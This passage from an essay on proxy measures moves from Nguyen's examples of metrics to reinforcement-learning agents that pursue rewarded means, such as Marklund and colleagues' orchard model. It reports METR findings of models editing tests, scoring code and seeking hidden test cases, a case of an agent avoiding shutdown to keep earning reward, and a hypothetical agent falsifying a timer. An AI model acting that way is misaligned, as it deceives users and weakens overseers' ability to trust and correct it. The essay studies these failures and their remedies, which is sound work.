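Without a common measure, people often can't compare things or check one another's judgements. Drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, Nguyen describes the *hide*, an old English unit of land defined as enough to support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil. In one respect it was a better measure than the acre, because a king could give each of his soldiers a hide and know they would all have a similar living. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, and a distant official, who could check an acre, had no way to tell whether they were being honest.

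A teacher's written comments can help a student far more than a grade, but an employer who has never met the teacher may not know how to interpret them. A grade average lets strangers compare students from different schools and lets students move between schools. It can also make it harder for officials to favour people they like. Nguyen gives the example of police statistics in New York, which at first exposed corruption and bias. Later, officers improved their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. He admits that he learned this story from a television drama, *The Wire*, so it only illustrates the point.

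Some large projects would hardly be possible without measures. Nguyen's examples are raising vaccination rates and cutting carbon emissions, where millions of people have to work towards the same target and track their progress. In both cases, the measure also stays close to what matters. A vaccination rate leaves out a good deal about public health, but a country can't easily raise the true rate without protecting more people. The benefit of having all families measure their success in the same way is much less clear.

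Nguyen therefore recommends using different values at different scales, as a federal country makes some laws nationally and leaves others to its towns. A doctor can work towards a national vaccination target without judging her friendships by numbers. This advice is persuasive, but it is easier for the doctor to follow than for the head of a law school, whose donors read the ranking even if she ignores it.

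An institution can also restore some of the limit a proxy loses when people pursue it for its own sake. If the district asked for five hours of arithmetic and gave no credit for a sixth, the school would have no reason to take the other five hours from music. But to choose five, someone would have to decide how much music was worth, and the district had hoped to avoid that question by testing only arithmetic.

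## Artificial agents rewarded for the means

A test score only indicates that pupils have learned something. Designers of artificial agents often reward a step that does help bring about the end, and this can go wrong in a different way. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that begins by acting at random may never find it, so designers often reward steps along the way as well.

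Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that in some environments even a small reward for a means can make an agent stop pursuing the end altogether.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the *reward* of a state is what the state is worth in itself to the person who sets the task. Its *value* also includes the rewards expected to follow from it. Reward and value correspond to end and means, though imperfectly, because a state's value includes its own reward.

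Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states, pictured here as an orchard with a robot that picks apples. The robot spends most of its time on the ground, where the reward is 0. On the ladder the reward is −1, because climbing uses power. Putting an apple in the basket earns a large reward, M. On the ground and on the ladder, the robot can choose to move or stay. If it tries to move from the ground, it reaches the ladder only if an apple is ripe, which has a small probability ε. Moving from the ladder always takes it to the basket, and from the basket it always returns to the ground.

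If M is 20 and ε is 1/100, the robot waits 100 steps on average for a ripe apple and spends one step on the ladder and one at the basket, so a round takes about 102 steps. The robot earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step, and no other behaviour earns more.

We find the value of being on the ladder by comparing the robot's upcoming rewards with its average reward. In the next two steps it will get −1 and then 20, and it will be back on the ground. Two average steps would give it only about 0.4, so being on the ladder is worth about 18.6 more than being on the ground. By the same calculation, being at the basket is worth about 19.8 more. The ladder therefore has a high value even though its reward is negative.

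### Staying on the ladder

Suppose that the designer wants to encourage climbing and pays the robot 1 for each step on the ladder, instead of charging it 1.

| What the robot does | True reward per step | Reward the designer pays per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits on the ground forever | 0 | 0 |
| Goes round, picking apples | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays on the ladder | −1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the reward the designer gives it will climb the ladder once and stay there. It could still collect a reward of 20 for an apple, but it would then have to wait about 100 steps on the ground before it could get any more reward. The true reward for staying is −1 a step, the worst possible result in this environment.

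The robot partly supports the four-step argument, because no time on the ladder is long enough. It already gets the highest reward available, so it keeps repeating the same behavior rather than looking for a taller ladder or a second one. Martin's aim differs because there is always a larger sum to pursue.

### How little confusion it takes

The designer's proxy mixes up what the ladder is worth in itself with what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflation* and define it exactly. A proxy reward *r̂* conflates the true reward *r* with the value *V* if, once we adjust its scale and its zero point, it is a mixture of the two:

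*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. The adjustment is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, would not change which behaviour earns the most.

When β is 0.1, the ladder's reward becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96. The other two rewards barely change, to 0 and 19.98. So a mixture with only one tenth value gives almost exactly the proxy in the table. In this orchard, the robot gets stuck whenever β is above about 0.06.

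Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this result to any degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that earns the most proxy reward has a true reward of −1 a step. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3, so for β = 0.1 the prize would have to be worth more than 900. In the orchard, however, a prize of 20 is enough.

The robot gets stuck roughly when β is greater than 1/M + ε. A small enough degree of conflation therefore does no harm in any particular orchard, but no degree is safe in every orchard. The danger is greatest when the end is very valuable and rarely available, which is also when a designer is most tempted to reward the steps towards it.

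Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that cause the problem. One is that the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward. If there were always a ripe apple, a round would take three steps and yield a proxy reward of 7 per step, so the robot would leave the ladder immediately. The other is that the agent can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average. If the ladder always tipped the robot into the basket after one step, rewarding the robot for being on the ladder would be harmless.

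The paper's imaginary AI therapist has both features. It treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks again and again. Human therapists often ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, and then for longer and longer. Suppose the AI is rewarded each time a patient resists briefly. A patient can be cured only once, and then no longer needs a therapist, but can resist for a minute any number of times. The AI would therefore earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

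Conflating means with ends could even make an agent avoid being switched off. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, an agent might resist shutdown because staying on helps it achieve some other goal. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the person wants the agent to shut down, but the agent earns reward for steps towards shutting down, so it may stay on to keep taking them.

### What a choice reveals

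A designer could reward a means without intending to, because many systems learn their rewards from human choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables, but her choice would be the same if she disliked them and ate them for her health. In that case, an assistant that served her vegetables more often would be making a mistake, and a healthier ice cream would suit her better.

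In a common method of learning rewards, people choose between pairs of short sequences of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that would make those choices likely. The method assumes that people compare only the total reward within each sequence. But a person may prefer a robot on a ladder to a robot on the ground because the ladder will let it reach an apple later. The method would then wrongly treat being on the ladder as rewarding in itself.

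Theorem 2 assumes that a person compares single steps from the same starting point, that her comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The learned reward of each state then equals the value she assigns to it, apart from a constant, so conflation is complete (β = 1). This holds even if her beliefs about what leads to what are false, in which case the agent would learn her mistakes as if they were things she wanted.

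In the orchard, the learned reward would be about 18.6 a step for staying on the ladder and about 0.38 for going round. According to Theorem 3, the prize no longer needs to be large either. With ε at 1/100, the robot gets stuck if an apple is worth more than about 1.01.

The assumption of unlimited data matters because, in the paper's model of choice, a person would choose the ground over the ladder only about once in 120 million comparisons. No real set of answers could establish that the difference was 18.6, but a much smaller difference would also keep the robot on the ladder. When people compare longer sequences, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, which is little reassurance given Theorem 1.

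The theorems about misalignment apply only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture. They still expect the anticipation of later rewards to influence those systems heavily. That is plausible, but the theorems do not show how often an agent would get stuck as a result.

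### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

Designers saw agents get stuck this way long before anyone proved a theorem about it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving closer to a goal. It learned to ride in circles near the goal, collecting reward on each approach without arriving. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing game in which an agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished a lap.

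In those cases people had written the rewards by hand, but Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. As Marklund and colleagues point out, completing the level ends the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once but could stay on the rung indefinitely.

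These agents fit the theory well, but they are old and played simple games. A designer who watched them for a minute could see what was wrong. The same kind of fault would be harder to notice in an AI therapist that helped its patients slightly but never cured them.

### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

The bicycle earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing by riding away. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy for this kind of mistake, now known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can express how promising it is. When the agent goes from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its normal reward plus

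Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 1 for each metre closer to the goal, riding from 50 metres away to 40 adds 10 to the reward and riding back to 50 subtracts 10, so a circle that ends where it began adds nothing. If later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, the designer also multiplies the new potential by γ, which makes the bonus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

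In the orchard, the robot's behavior depends on how the designer uses the values. Suppose they serve as potentials: 0 on the ground, 18.6 on the ladder and 19.8 at the basket. The robot gains 18.6 when it climbs and another 1.2 at the basket, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the ground, so a full round still earns 19. If it stays on the ladder, its potential does not change, and it loses 1 a step as before. If the designer had used the same values directly as rewards, the robot would have stayed on the ladder forever.

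A robot rewarded in this way has a reason to climb the ladder but no reason to stay on it. The bonus is later deducted from the robot's reward, so the ladder remains a means.

Shaping protects the true reward only if the designer already knows it. If a system learns from human choices and can't tell reward from value, nobody knows which part of what it learned to reward for its own sake and which part to use only for shaping. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues studied a learned reward that avoids the worst of this problem by measuring how good an action is compared with the best one available. Marklund and colleagues report that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the measure is exact, but that agents did poorly in Knox's experiments when it was only approximate. The best actions all score zero on this measure, so an error that gave a useless loop a score slightly above zero could attract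 the agent to it.

### Language models with bounded goals

The agents described so far maximised whatever their designers rewarded. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so they might seem less likely to pursue a quantity without limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this by giving simple control tasks to two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played each task ten times, for 100 steps each time, and saw the full history of its actions and rewards.

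In one task, both models usually managed to keep a single level near a target, as a body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. In another, they had to keep two independent levels near a target of 100, with a reward for every unit they added and a much larger penalty for straying more than 10 from the target. Both models sometimes drove one level far too high, often after doing well for many steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 310 units to one level, then 315, 320 and 325, and ended almost 11,000 above the target. Adding 325 units earned it 325 points, while the penalty for that step was about 110,000.

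Another task had two totals that could grow forever, but with diminishing returns. At each step, the models chose how to split 10 units between them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from the eleventh step onwards and finished with 1,076 in the first and 154 in the second. By then, ten more units in the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much as ten more in the first, not counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions to balance the totals improved performance but did not prevent such failures.

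The rewards correctly penalised excess, so these models lost points for behaviour that looked greedy and were not gaming a proxy. They also did not always take too much. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overharvest, but GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little, repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose present their results as evidence about behaviour, not its cause. They suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to fall back on maximising and training that simply adds different rewards together. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours the hypothesis that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The run of 310, 315, 320 and 325 looks more like counting than like a desire for more. The paper gives examples of failures but no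 overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so it does not show how often current models would fail.

*Technical Report* (2025), a study of how language-model agents drift from their assigned goals, has a result closer to a means becoming an end. In some of its simulations, the longer agents spent working on an instrumental goal, the further the goals they stated at the end were from their original ones. Simmel thought that people who concentrate on the next step may lose sight of where it leads, and these agents seem to do something similar within a single conversation.

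### Agents that go after the score

More capable models game their proxies, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives them programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer that the scorer used to check their work.

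The behaviour continued in newer models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that cheating was widespread on hard evaluation tasks and that some agents searched for hidden test cases.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby files. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) says that recent evidence suggests more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Fooling a well-designed test takes skill, so better models may simply have more ways to do it.

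### Is the score an end?

These agents' behaviour alone does not show that they want a high score for its own sake, the way Martin wants money. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent edits the timer so that it always shows one second. The agent might be pursuing a low reading as an end, or as a means to something else, such as the user's approval. It might have thought a low reading was what the user wanted. Or training might have given it a habit of making numbers improve, with no aim behind it.

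A researcher would have to change the circumstances to separate these explanations. If the agent misunderstood the request, telling it that the user cares about real speed should make it leave the timer alone. If it wanted approval, it should stop when the user can see the edit and dislikes it. A habit might disappear in an unfamiliar setting. If the agent pursued the number for its own sake, it should look for new ways to change it whenever the old ones were blocked, even when nobody would see the result.

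None of these tests is decisive. An agent that wants approval might also leave the timer alone after a clear instruction, and one that wants the number might leave it alone if it expected to be caught. Researchers can also ask the agent what its goals are, and *Technical Report* found that the goals its agents stated generally matched what they did. But a model that has learned to repeat a pattern of actions could equally have learned a particular way to describe it.

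Knowing how an agent was trained does not settle the matter either. Maier and colleagues criticise what they call the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the belief that a trained model achieves the best possible result on the measure used in training. They give three reasons it fails: the model may be too small to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution even for that sample. For example, a model trained to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when the background is unusual.

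Even if designers reward an agent for its score, it may pursue something else that coincided with high scores in training. The robot on the ladder is easier to understand because the argument assumes that it maximises the designer's rewards. Claiming that a real agent does so would require evidence.

For many practical purposes, it hardly matters whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or wanted the score. If it falsified a timer, the user has a slow program either way. The difference matters more for predicting what the agent will do next, because clearer instructions would correct a misunderstanding but not a desire for the score.

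### Setting a limit from outside

If we can't be sure what an agent is pursuing, or have rewarded it for the wrong thing, we might at least limit how far it goes, for example by giving it bounded targets. Three Laws, a research collective working on this idea, wants designers to move from "maximise forever" to keeping a healthy equilibrium. The essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues for goals like those that regulate a body, where too much is as bad as too little.

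Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with such targets, or with diminishing returns, so that balancing several goals earns more reward than maximising one. In their view, targets typically suit biological ends, which are bounded, while diminishing returns suit instrumental objectives, which are unbounded. This is almost the reverse of Aristotle's view that means have a limit and ends do not. Showing models a bounded reward was not enough to prevent failures in their experiments, but those models had not been trained on it, so whether such training would work remains open.

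A bounded target helps only if the bound applies to the right quantity. The robot's reward for being on the ladder is already limited to 1 per step, but the robot stays there because it can collect that reward forever. If the designer rewarded being on the ladder only once per apple, staying would soon earn nothing and the robot would go back to picking. But a designer who knew enough to make this rule would already know that the ladder was a means. Even an agent with a good target may keep checking that it has reached the target, as in the paperclip case.

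Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in 2016. Her *quantiliser* starts with a range of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a human might take, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from a top fraction, say the best 10 per cent, instead of always taking the best action. If one in 10,000 of the original actions would be disastrous, the chance that it picks one is at most one in 1,000, because even if all the disastrous actions rank in the top tenth, their share there is only ten times their share of the full range.

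This works well in the orchard if human apple-pickers rarely linger on the ladder. If they stay for another time step only once in 1,000 times, a 10 per cent quantiliser will stay once in 100 times, so it earns almost the full 0.19 a step. But if they stay one time in ten, staying makes up the whole of the top 10 per cent, and the quantiliser never comes down.

A quantiliser is only as safe as the behaviour it starts from. Its limit on the chance of disaster also weakens when it makes many separate choices, since two in a row can multiply that chance by a hundred. Even choosing from the top 10 per cent of actions may be too selective if the proxy sometimes has the enormous errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered.

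Designers can also stop training early, before the agent finds the most extreme ways to raise its reward. This might have prevented some of the cheating METR describes, if learning to rewrite a scorer takes a lot of training. It would probably not have helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to reach the ladder before it can reach the key, and with less training it might have stopped lower on the ladder.

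Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model. They reason that the objective will always differ from what the developers intended, and that nobody can predict when further optimisation will make this difference seriously harmful. If a capable agent also seeks to preserve itself and gain resources, people might permanently lose control of it.

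The argument is strongest where it appeals to irreversible harm, since a developer who doesn't know where such harm begins has good reason to proceed slowly. But this uncertainty doesn't show that the danger point is near. Maier and colleagues call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, but whether it applies depends on how the largest errors behave, which they say we cannot know. Their conclusion also relies on instrumental convergence, which philosophers dispute. And if we can't locate the danger point, we can't tell whether a particular limit leaves a margin before it or is already past it.

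Limiting optimisation also does little about the mistake in the orchard. The robot there can only wait on the ground, pick apples or stay on the ladder. As long as the designer rewards each step on the ladder, staying there earns the most reward, and the robot needs hardly any optimisation to find that out.
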